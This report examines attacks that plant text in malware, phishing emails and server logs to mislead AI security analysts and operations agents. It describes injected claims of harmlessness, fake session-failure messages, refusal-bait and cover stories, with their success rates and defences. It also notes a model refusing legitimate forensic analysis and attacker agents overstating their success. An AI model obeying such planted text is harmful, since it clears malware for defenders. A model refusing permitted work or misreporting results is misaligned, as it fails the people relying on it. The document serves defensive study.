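Experience with curl suggests that AI is better at finding bugs than at judging their importance. In May 2026, a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but the curl team accepted only one. Three of the others were limitations that curl's documentation already described. OSS Scanner had classified 45 of its findings as vulnerabilities and 23 as ordinary bugs, and the team disagreed with 40 of those 45 classifications, partly because it had recently raised its standards for minor flaws. Neither scan measured how often AI would reject a genuine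 report. In triage, that error is more dangerous than accepting a false one, and an attacker might cause it deliberately by writing text to mislead the model.

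## Malware and logs written to mislead an AI analyst

Some malware authors already put text in their files for language models to read. The text has no effect when the malware runs. It is meant to make an AI analyst reach the wrong verdict or no verdict.

VirusTotal's Code Insight uses a language model to summarise what submitted code does, and Microsoft's Copilot in Defender helps security teams identify malicious files. Attackers have good reason to mislead these tools, because a human analyst may never look at a file they wrongly clear during triage.

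### The question and the file in one stream of text

Large programs do not fit in a language model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Practical systems therefore extract the parts most likely to be informative, such as readable strings, the names of imported functions and the product's name and version number. They add these to the analyst's question, and the model receives both as a single sequence of tokens. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALIBI* that the malware's author controls part of this evidence.

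Suppose an analyst asks a model whether a file is malicious, and the file contains a string with a request to report it as clean. The model bases its answer on all the text it receives, and the words don't show who wrote them. Developers train models to follow the user and ignore instructions in documents, but this training doesn't always work. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes the weakness as a lack of dependable boundaries between trusted instructions and untrusted content.

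A language model responds to what a text means, so an attacker can give it orders, excuses or false information. The text that fooled Cylance's classifier, by contrast, did not have to make sense.

### Three strategies found in real malware

The simplest strategy is to claim that the file is harmless. FRUITSHELL is a short script that connects a victim's computer to an attacker, who can then control it remotely. Its author put a two-line comment at the top telling AI systems that they did not need to analyse the file and that it only generated prime numbers, though the script contains no code for doing so.

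*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a study for the security research group Cisco Talos, calls FRUITSHELL the first malware of this type. The study's samples go back to January 2025, and Google's threat intelligence group has reported FRUITSHELL in real use. FRUITSHELL's author may not have been a criminal, because Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes it as a tool for penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems. The malware therefore does not identify a particular group or target. In the 15 months after someone first uploaded it to VirusTotal, Fetterman found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four unrelated actors.

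A second strategy is to fake signs that the model's own session is failing. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a Mac program that steals passwords and browser data and lets an attacker run commands. Someone uploaded it to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026, and researchers at the security company SentinelOne noticed it in early June through an update to Apple's built-in malware protection. The program contains 38 fake system messages reporting problems such as expired access, a lack of memory, a full disk and repeated failures. These are meant to make an AI analyst abandon the job, cut it short or refuse to continue.

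The messages also imitate the markers that an analysis program might place around a file's contents. The model could therefore treat the file as finished and the messages as coming from the analysis program. SentinelLABS attributes the malware with high confidence to a group of Mac attacks aligned with North Korea, based on Apple's detection rules for it and for a related sample. The file did not contain the operator's settings, and the report identifies no victim.

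GuardBreaker, the third example, exploits a model's safety training. The Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 added a comment to a malicious script asking for help building a nuclear weapon. A model that refused the request might also stop reading before it reached the harmful code. ESET found the script in an attack on a target in Ukraine, where it was meant to install MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses to deliver further malware. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (Markovic, 2026) reported the discovery on 31 August, and ESET published a fuller account on 10 September.

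FRUITSHELL's comment is meant to produce a false negative. The other two strategies are meant to prevent a verdict, which helps the attacker only if the defender lets a file through when the analysis fails.

The intent is clear in all three cases because the text serves no other purpose, but it is less clear whether the attacks succeeded. SentinelLABS does not report testing Gaslight's messages on a model. VirusTotal's static engines, which examine a program without running it, had not detected the file, but the messages probably didn't contribute to this because they were meant for language models. ESET infers from GuardBreaker's comment that UAC-0099 expected to encounter an AI system, but the comment does not show whether the target had one. Successful attacks may also be under-reported, because a file that an AI analyst wrongly clears is less likely to reach a researcher.

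ESET lists several similar attempts in code packages that programmers download and reuse. In one campaign, researchers found fake system instructions, material meant to trigger a refusal, and an order to report the package as clean. In another, a package contained the phrase "You're absolutely right!" repeated tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window before the model reached the malicious script.

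### How often the inserted text works

Fetterman examined 84 samples, collected between January 2025 and July 2026, from four malware families: FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. In tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35 per cent of runs, and Fetterman calls the results inconsistent. The 35 per cent figure does not measure how often real attacks have succeeded.

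Even so, a 35 per cent success rate could be useful to an attacker, because the text takes almost no effort to add. A defender could analyse each file several times. If the runs were independent, a file with a 35 per cent chance of misleading the model would mislead it three times in a row only about 4 per cent of the time. But a text that misleads a model once is probably more likely to mislead it again, so the real benefit of repeating the analysis would be smaller.

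Crude instructions seem to do worse. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (June 2025) described a malware prototype whose author told AI models to ignore all their previous instructions. This failed against some of the models the researchers tried. The sample looked like an experiment or an isolated component, and the researchers could only guess at the author's motive.

The internet company Cloudflare ran a much larger test after finding an unusual script in March 2026 on Workers, its service for running customers' code. The script came from customers who were using Workers to relay internet traffic, and it contained thousands of lines of repeated notices to AI in several languages. For *Adversarial deception* (2026), Cloudflare added similar notices to 100 scripts it knew to be malicious or abusive and had seven language models classify them. The experiment took 18,400 calls to the models,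 which the report does not name.

A few notices helped the attacker against some models, but large numbers tended to expose the attack. One of the cheaper models detected 90 per cent of the original scripts but only 67 per cent after the researchers added 20 notices. With 1,000 notices, another cheap model detected 91 per cent, and one of the most advanced models improved from 67 to 76 per cent. Language could also matter, as large numbers of notices in Russian raised one model's detection rate by 14 percentage points.

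Cloudflare also compared results by the share of the file that the notices took up.

| Share of the file taken up by notices | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| None | 67.3% |
| Under 1% | 53.3% |
| Over 25% | 99% |

Cloudflare concludes that subtle notices work best, but its table is weaker evidence for this than it appears because file size also affects detection. Twenty notices take up a smaller share of a large file than of a small one. Whether or not the scripts contained notices, the models detected nearly all malicious scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12 to 18 per cent of those over 3 megabytes. Some of the drop to 53.3 per cent may therefore come from file size. In one size range, adding 20 notices raised detection by 4.9 points. The drop from 90 to 67 per cent is more convincing because it comes from comparing the same scripts with and without notices.

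The result for large files suggests that an attacker may not need to include text aimed at the model. Most of the code in these files came from ordinary software libraries, and the models missed the few malicious lines even when the whole file fit in the context window.

### Why false facts are harder to filter than orders

A filter can search for orders to an AI system because they look out of place in most software. False product names and false descriptions of what a program does are harder to filter out, because genuine software contains names and descriptions too. Removing all such text would also remove useful evidence. To decide whether a description is true, the defender has to check something other than its wording.

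In a test, Choi and colleagues added to malicious programs text that falsely presented each one as part of a legitimate security product. The text did not change what the programs did. Security products, like malware, often monitor other programs, record activity and start automatically, so the text explained the suspicious features without hiding them.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a program is malicious, then finds that it can record keystrokes and capture the screen. If 40 per cent of malware can do both, but only 2 per cent of ordinary software can, the probability rises to 69 per cent. Now suppose the analyst believes the program is either a security product or malware posing as one. If 40 per cent of security products can also do both, the probability stays at 10 per cent, because the finding is equally likely either way. The analyst has considered the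 evidence but has wrongly compared the program with security products instead of ordinary software.

The researchers used 50 malicious Windows programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that newer ones have since replaced, judged 35 of them malicious before the attack. The table shows how many of those 35 it judged harmless after the attack.

| Text added to the program | Files then judged harmless |
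|---|---|
| Direct orders to the model | 0 of 35 (0%) |
| Cover story | 30 of 35 (86%) |
| Cover story, with the model told to verify claims | 42.9% |
| Cover story in Linux programs | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Two other models, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, were harder to mislead. They often kept their verdicts, but with lower severity ratings and less confidence. This can still help an attacker, because a busy team may check files marked "malicious" before those marked "suspicious".

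The attacker in the experiment had only one attempt per file and used a story fixed in advance. An attacker who could see the verdicts and revise the story might do better. On the other hand, the models received only extracted evidence and did not observe the programs running. The test is therefore a good measure of an AI analyst working alone, but not of a complete security product.

FRUITSHELL's comment contained an order and a false claim that the script generated prime numbers, but anyone who read the script could see that it did not. The cover stories were harder to refute because they fitted the code. Park and colleagues saw the same difference with false vulnerability reports.

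### Hidden instructions in phishing emails

The same weakness affects AI assistants that summarise email. In October 2026, the security company Barracuda described a phishing email with one lure for the recipient and another for the recipient's assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters based on sender reputation.

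The email tried to get the recipient to open a password-protected attachment, and included the password. Such attachments are hard for security software to inspect, and opening this one would have led to stolen passwords or malware. The email also contained hidden text that could make an AI assistant describe it as genuine or urgent. Someone who would have ignored the email might open it because their assistant recommended it.

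Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for an assistant to add an urgent task to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who followed the assistant's summary might then send money to the attacker. Barracuda did not say how widespread the phishing campaign was, and Mascellino's account mentions no case of an assistant obeying.

### False telemetry and agents that run computer systems

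Telemetry is the logs and measurements that computer systems produce about their own operation. Some companies use AI agents to read telemetry, diagnose faults and repair them, a practice known as AIOps. These agents can do more damage than an AI analyst that only gives verdicts, because they can change the systems they manage.

An attacker may be able to write to the logs without breaking in. For example, a web server may record the address of every page that a visitor requests, including pages that do not exist, so a visitor can request an address that contains a message to the AI agent reading the logs. An attacker could cause real errors with their requests and use the message to falsely blame a program and recommend a replacement. An agent that believed the message might install software chosen by the attacker.

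Pasquini and colleagues tested attacks on these agents in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, first released in August 2025. According to the summary in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), specially written requests fed the agents misleading telemetry, and the agents then compromised the computer clusters they were managing. Unlike an attacker on a power grid, who has to tamper with meters or their signals, this attacker only has to send requests that the system will record.

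Pasquini and colleagues proposed a defence that uses the regular structure of telemetry. In the web server example, the server supplies the time and the error code, and the visitor supplies the requested address. Before the agent reads the log, a program can remove or replace the parts that outsiders wrote. In the experiments, this blocked the attacks without making the agents worse at their normal work. An attacker could still cause real errors, but could no longer add text explaining them to the agent.

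The method suits logs because an agent usually doesn't need the visitor's exact words. It would be much less useful for email, where the sender writes almost everything that matters.

Dividing work among several agents can make injected text more dangerous. *When Binaries Talk Back* (2026) cites experiments by Chang and colleagues in which attackers used injected text to make GPT-4o run code. The attacks succeeded 2 to 4 per cent of the time against single agents and 72 to 80 per cent against Magentic-One, a system of cooperating agents. Chang and colleagues attribute the increase to the way such systems retrieve information, delegate tasks and give each agent only part of the context. An agent may receive a request from another agent without any indication that it originated in an attacker's file.

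A company can limit the damage by giving each agent only the permissions it needs. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a system for cloud engineering that checks each agent's identity and permissions and isolates its work. In an evaluation, every run ended either in a verified deployment or in a recorded failure after a limited number of attempts. Such limits can stop an agent from acting on a false log, although the log can still mislead it.

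### Treating text from a file only as evidence

Fetterman recommends building AI analysts to treat text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. SentinelLABS gives similar advice and adds that developers should be prepared to keep hostile content away from the model entirely.

One way to attempt the separation is to put markers around the file's contents and tell the model not to obey anything between them. If the markers are always the same, malware can imitate them, as Gaslight's imitation markers show. A program could instead choose a random marker for each file, which the malware's author couldn't predict. The model would still have to follow the instruction to disregard commands between the markers, and it can't do so reliably.

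Even a perfect separation would not stop the cover stories in *ALIBI*, because the models treated them as evidence, as Fetterman recommends, rather than as orders. The models still gave them too much weight. Choi and colleagues therefore propose separating facts that the defender has verified from claims that the attacker could have written. For example, a tool can establish that a program imports a screen-capture function, but the statement that it does so for security monitoring is only a claim.

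They tried to get a model to make this distinction by prompting it to verify claims. The prompt roughly halved the number of malicious programs the model judged harmless, but 42.9 per cent still got through. The model had little to verify the claims with, because it saw only evidence extracted from the same file. Giving it the result of an independent check, such as whether the program carries the named company's digital signature, would probably help more than asking it to be careful.

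### Removing the text or searching for it

Comments have no effect on how a script runs, so a program can delete them before the model reads the code. Cloudflare calls this step "trivial but highly effective", and it would remove the inserted text from both FRUITSHELL and GuardBreaker. Cloudflare also recommends replacing variable names with neutral ones, because a friendly name can influence the model too.

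Misleading text is harder to remove from compiled programs. Gaslight's messages and the cover stories in *ALIBI* are data inside the program, where genuine software keeps error messages, internet addresses and other text that an analyst may need. A filter that removed all the text stored there would deprive the model of some of its best evidence.

Defenders can also search for the inserted text. Fetterman argues that it must always be in plain text and is therefore always detectable. Malware can hide its code by encrypting it until the program runs, but a model that only reads the file couldn't interpret an encrypted message.

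The text is not "always detectable" if that means a filter will always recognise it. *When Binaries Talk Back* cites tests of a detector by Crawford and colleagues. The detector found all 20 attacks in lists of a program's strings, but only 15 of 24 in decompiled code, which is source code reconstructed from the finished program. When attackers adapted their text to the detector, they evaded it in 13 of 20 cases. Phishing emails can also hide instructions in encoded data or between invisible characters, according to Barracuda. A filter should therefore examine the text as the model will receive it, after any decoding. The cover stories are a different problem, because a filter can read their full text and find nothing unusual.

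### Using the text as a sign of malice

An order to an AI analyst is useful evidence for the defender when a search finds one, because an honest programmer has little reason to tell a malware scanner to ignore a file. Talos searches for such text, and Fetterman used the identical comment to connect FRUITSHELL with nine other scripts. In Cloudflare's test, detection reached 99 per cent when the notices took up more than a quarter of the file.

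Text addressed to an AI should not be enough to classify a file as malicious. Programmers may leave notes for AI coding assistants, security researchers store examples of attacks, and companies write instructions into their own AI products. Cloudflare warns that a scanner could misclassify such software just because its documentation is too insistent. A rule that searched for any mention of AI would produce many false positives. It would produce fewer if it searched only for requests to skip analysis or report a file as clean.

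A request that works 35 per cent of the time may still hurt the attacker overall if its failures draw attention to a file that might have passed unnoticed. Attackers who realise this may prefer a cover story, which is less conspicuous.

### What to do when the model refuses or fails

Whether Gaslight and GuardBreaker succeed depends on what a defender does after the model stops. If a program blocks a file only when the model returns the word "malicious", a refusal, an error message or a blank answer has the same effect as "harmless". ESET advises defenders to treat missing output as a reason for further checks. If they do this after every refusal, GuardBreaker's comment will draw more scrutiny to the script.

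An AI model can fail even without a cleverly written message. With 1,000 or more notices in a file, two of the advanced models in Cloudflare's test sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal. Cloudflare excluded answers in the wrong format when it calculated detection rates by the share of notices, so a real system that let files through after such answers would do worse than those rates.

Models can also refuse legitimate work when nobody is trying to provoke a refusal. During a security breach in July 2026, the main cloud language model used by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, refused to analyse forensic data. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* calls this a "safety penalty", because protections against misuse hinder defenders. A team that relies on a single model therefore needs a backup, such as a different model or a person.

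If a company sends every file its model fails on to a person, an attacker can overload its analysts. When the company scans 10,000 files a day and the model fails on 20, an analyst may be able to check them all. An attacker who sent 1,000 files designed to cause refusals would overwhelm analysts as a flood of false alarms would. The company could instead hold each file the model fails on and send it first to tools that do not use a language model. Analysts would then have fewer files to check, although some harmless files would arrive late.

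### Combining the model with ordinary analysis

Ordinary security tools are useful because text written for a language model usually does not affect them. A sandbox, an isolated computer where defenders can safely run suspicious programs, records what a program does regardless of how its author describes it. Choi and colleagues did not design their attack to defeat sandboxes, digital signature checks or human experts.

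These tools also have weaknesses. Some malware behaves normally when it detects a sandbox, and UAC-0099 has checked victims' computers for well-known analysis programs. Changing a file to mislead a model can also affect other detectors by accident. In the *ALIBI* experiment, 10 of the 39 programs that Windows Defender had detected got past it after the changes. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the files' altered structure, not to the misleading story.

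How the defender combines the results matters as much as which tools they use. Suppose ordinary tools detect 90 per cent of malicious files, and the team then lets a language model dismiss alarms that it considers false. If inserted text makes the model dismiss 35 per cent of the real alarms, the share of malicious files that the team catches falls to

0.90 × (1 − 0.35) = 0.585

or 58.5 per cent. But if the model can only add alarms, the team still catches at least 90 per cent. If a higher score means more suspicion, this rule is

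combined score = max(ordinary score, model's score)

Text that lowers the model's score cannot push the combined score below the ordinary score. A monotonic classifier gives similar protection against text added to a file.

The drawback is also similar. A model that can only add alarms cannot clear false ones, and clearing them is one of the main reasons to use a model for triage. A compromise would be to let it clear an alarm only when an independent check supports its reasons. For example, it could dismiss an alarm about a supposed security product if the file had a valid signature from the company that makes the product. Gaslight would fail this check because it has only an "ad hoc" signature, which does not identify a developer.

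Ordinary analysis can also help with very large files. Cloudflare recommends separating a script's own code from the standard libraries packed around it. A program can compare those libraries with the published originals and remove the parts that match. The model then has much less to read, and any library code an attacker has altered stays in the file because it doesn't match the original.

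## How often these attacks are seen, and what official rules require

Gaslight and GuardBreaker show that some attackers now write text for AI analysts, but known examples are still few, and the Talos study included only 84 samples. There is also little evidence on how often attackers deceive defenders in other ways, and much of it comes from companies that sell security products.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

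Most attackers who fool machine learning do it with simple tricks, according to Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by an optimised input. They also obtained data from a security company whose detector used deep learning to recognise phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 phishing pages, so experts had to check them by hand.

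Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the detector's training data. For 100 of them, two researchers tried to infer how the attacker had evaded the detector. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints the counts. The company's name appeared in a different style on 25 pages, the logo was blurry on 23, the attacker had cropped something on 20, the name was missing from 16, and the logo was missing from 13. Some pages combined several of these tricks, none of which requires computing a gradient.

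The researchers could not ask the attackers what they intended, and a blurry logo may not have been the reason the detector struggled. The sample also leaves out every page that the detector confidently passed as harmless. An optimised attack might produce such pages, since it can make a classifier confident in a wrong answer. The data therefore show that simple tricks are common, but do not rule out optimised attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this, writing that perhaps real attackers do compute gradients but "we cannot prove it (yet)".

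Later papers often repeat the finding without adding much evidence. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) both cite it, so the three are closer to one source than to three. Smith and Ingram add that an attacker who has already broken into an AI system can often tamper with the model or its data directly, which is easier than calculating a deceptive input.

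In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested seven detectors on 451,514 real phishing pages collected between July 2021 and July 2023, and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Leaving out the logo was enough to defeat detectors that identify a page by its logo. Some of these pages may have been careless work rather than attempts at evasion, because their makers were not necessarily facing these detectors. The researchers also altered logos themselves and found that both simple and optimised changes could defeat logo-based detectors, so an attacker who can succeed with simple changes has little reason to learn how to make optimised ones.

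### The cost of a successful attack

A classifier is usually one part of a security product. Facebook's spam detector, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks that arrive in bulk, so few messages reach the deep learning in the last layer. The system also delays its response, which makes it hard for an attacker to learn from queries.

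Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by its number of queries and ignore the attacker's working time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 and the third-placed team 608. But the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution, and the winning team was the last. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues also examined 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from four leading security conferences, and only three gave a cost in money.

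A phishing page also has to deceive a person after it gets past the detector. If each attempt costs c, evades the detector with probability p and then deceives the victim with probability q, the average cost of a success is

c / (p × q)

Suppose blurring the logo on a page costs $1, and the page then evades the detector 10 per cent of the time and deceives half of its visitors. Each success costs $20. If an optimised page costs $20, evades the detector 80 per cent of the time and deceives the same share of visitors, each success costs $50, so the attacker is better off blurring the logo even though it usually fails.

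A change that helps a phishing page evade a detector can also make the page less likely to fool people. Yuan and colleagues showed phishing pages to 470 people in the United States. Half saw ordinary phishing pages, and half saw pages that had evaded a detector. Added typing errors made the fraud easier to notice, but a new background image did not. People also recognised real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector more often than ordinary ones. All participants knew they were looking for phishing, so they probably did better than they would have at home.

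### What language models have made cheaper

Apruzzese and colleagues quote a tweet by Konstantin Berlin, the head of Sophos AI, who argued that optimisation is "not the expensive part" of an attack and that most of the effort goes into engineering a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious feature in common. Language models can now do much of that engineering.

Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an attacker's project that the company discovered in May 2026. About a dozen AI agents wrote malware and tested it on virtual machines protected by Sophos and CrowdStrike, with an unprotected machine for comparison. The agents read published articles on hacking techniques, tried to reproduce the techniques, and revised whatever the security products caught. They produced nearly 80 modules, which tested more than 70 evasion techniques, and Sophos estimates that they did weeks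 of work in days. The agents reported almost universal success in their notes, but Sophos found that the evidence did not fully support this. The same attacker later stole data and deployed ransomware.

This was a faster version of the old method of testing malware against antivirus products until it gets through. Sophos does not mention gradients. The case therefore fits the argument that attackers choose what is cheap, but it shows that their choice could change. If an agent cut the cost of the optimised page in the example from $20 to $4, each success would cost $10, half as much as with the blurred logo. Agents that can reproduce techniques from hacking blogs might also be able to reproduce published attacks on classifiers.

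### What two security companies counted

Sophos also reviewed a year of cases from its managed detection and response service, in which its analysts watch customers' systems for attacks. According to Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware*, 86 cases between 2 July 2025 and 29 June 2026 were tagged as involving AI. The reviewers confirmed 34 as real attacks involving AI. Another 25 were alarms set off by legitimate AI tools for programmers, and 27 mentioned AI only incidentally.

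Sophos then added four cases that its analysts had found in other ways, including the malware-testing project, for a total of 38. In 30 of these, attackers impersonated AI software. Typically, someone searched for an AI coding tool, clicked on a malicious advertisement and reached a fake site whose instructions led them to install malware. Attackers used AI themselves in only three of the 38 cases, always with a person in control.

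Fake AI sites are fabricated data, but they deceive people who want to install software, not defenders. Sophos describes only one attempt to fool a classifier, the malware-testing project, and no poisoning of a detector's training data. However, a search for cases tagged "AI" could easily miss such attacks. An analyst would have no reason to add that tag to a malicious file padded with text from a video game, like those that fooled Cylance.

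For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 malware samples with any link to AI, even if this was only "ChatGPT" in a file name. It then searched its customers' records for them. Twelve samples, or 3 per cent, had appeared on customers' computers, and between 15 and 20 had appeared in the records of its file-scanning service. Most of the rest were demonstrations by researchers, files that companies used to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with an AI-themed name.

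Eight of the twelve are versions of FunkSec, ransomware that a language model probably helped to write. (The report's text gives seven, but its list of files has eight.) Another, a fake recipe application, reached more than 50 organisations. The 3 per cent figure is a share of samples. It is a poor measure of the number of attacks because one successful file can reach many victims.

Two of the twelve used digital signatures to look trustworthy. The recipe application carried a signature from a company whose certificate has since been revoked, and the signature at first made static detection less likely to flag the application. The other file posed as a Dropbox installer and had a signature naming Dropbox, Inc. An AI analyst would need to verify that the certificate belonged to the named company before dismissing an alarm because the file was signed.

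Unit 42 says that its products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer and that none needed a new method of detection. But its list contains only files already identified as malware, so it excludes any malware that nobody has recognised. The endpoint records also cover only December 2024 to June 2025, ending more than a year before publication, so they cannot include samples written after that.

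### Why successful deception is undercounted

Failed attacks are much easier to count than successful ones. Suppose attackers send 1,000 altered files to a company, whose detector blocks 900 and passes 100. If the company later discovers five of those 100, it will record 905 attacks and a success rate of 0.6 per cent, when the true rate is 10 per cent.

Sophos learned about the malware-testing project only because the attacker left the tools on a device it could examine. It concludes that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can prove. Its figures and Unit 42's are still useful, but both companies sell protection and benefit if customers believe that the threat is real and that existing products can stop it.

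Public databases have similar gaps. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) compares nine collections. In July 2026, they ranged from 31 case studies at MITRE to more than 16,600 entries at the OECD. Few cover attacks on AI systems, and most rely on news reports instead of reports from victims, though the news rarely covers a detector that lets a malicious file through.

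Definitions also affect the count. Bieringer and colleagues define an AI security incident as one that affects an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability and causes harm. This definition would exclude Skylight's tests on Cylance, which harmed nobody, and a forged scan that misled a radiologist who was not using AI.

Even a company that suspects an attack may not know how to investigate it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists manipulated inputs among the incidents for which there is no clear way to detect the attack, identify the attacker or repair the damage. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts but found few documented attacks outside research. They think attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers, but they recommend preparing for attacks on AI because the damage could be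 severe.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers to include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks that use poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components or inputs designed to make a model err. The article sets no maximum error rate and does not require a system to withstand every attack.

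These duties do not apply yet. An amendment of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some in critical infrastructure. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement partly to delays in preparing the technical standards that developers were supposed to follow.

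Many of the systems in the earlier cases would probably fall outside Article 15 even then. An AI tool that reads lung scans could be high-risk as a medical device, but a malware scanner or spam filter usually would not be high-risk. A recital in the Act says that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components.

It is also unclear how the wording applies to a forged scan. If an attacker adds a convincing tumour and the AI tool reports cancer, the tool has described the image correctly, so one could argue that the failure lay in the hospital's handling of the file rather than in the model.

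### Which requirements can be tested

Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which implies that existing ones are insufficient. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also identify shortcomings in the provisions and offer their analysis as a basis for standards and benchmarks. The table applies the Act's main requirements to the kinds of test described earlier.

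| Requirement | What a tester can check today | What has no agreed measure |
|---|---|---|
| State the system's accuracy | Whether the stated figure holds on a given set of test data | How well those data represent real use |
| Resist deceptive inputs | How often a particular attack succeeds | Which attacks to try, what the attacker knows and what rate is acceptable |
| Resist poisoned data | Whether the developer records where data came from and detects later changes | Whether the finished model contains an unknown backdoor |
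| Detect and respond to attacks | Whether the developer can restore an earlier version | How many successful attacks go unnoticed |

The result of a test can depend on the choice of attacker. In tests by Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, one Android malware detector stopped nearly all attacks or almost none, depending on whether the attacker knew about the whole defence. Its developer could truthfully report either figure. A mathematical guarantee avoids this problem, but it may cover only changes far smaller than a real attacker would make, as with randomised smoothing.

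The Act also requires high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short for an attack that builds up gradually. Someone who poisoned a detector a year before using the backdoor might leave no record for investigators to find.

### What the rules leave to the security team

Article 15 concerns the design of an AI system, so its duties fall mainly on the company that develops it. The Act gives organisations that use high-risk systems other duties, such as keeping logs. But Article 15 does not require a hospital to sign its scans, or a security team to investigate a file when its AI analyst refuses to answer. Whether defenders took these steps determined whether several of the attacks described earlier could succeed.

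Official guidance covers more of this subject, but it is voluntary. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, for organisations that use AI as well as those that build it. It advises them to choose reliable sources, record the provenance of their data, and use hashes and digital signatures to detect changes. An auditor can check whether an organisation does these things but, as with signed meter readings and scans, the checks cannot show that the data were true to begin with.

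NIST has also been adapting its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. A preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, released in December 2025, covers the protection of AI systems, the use of AI for defence, and resistance to attackers who use AI. The part on using AI for defence is most relevant to a team that relies on an AI analyst someone else built. Like the framework it is based on, the profile describes outcomes to work towards but does not set error rates that a product must meet.
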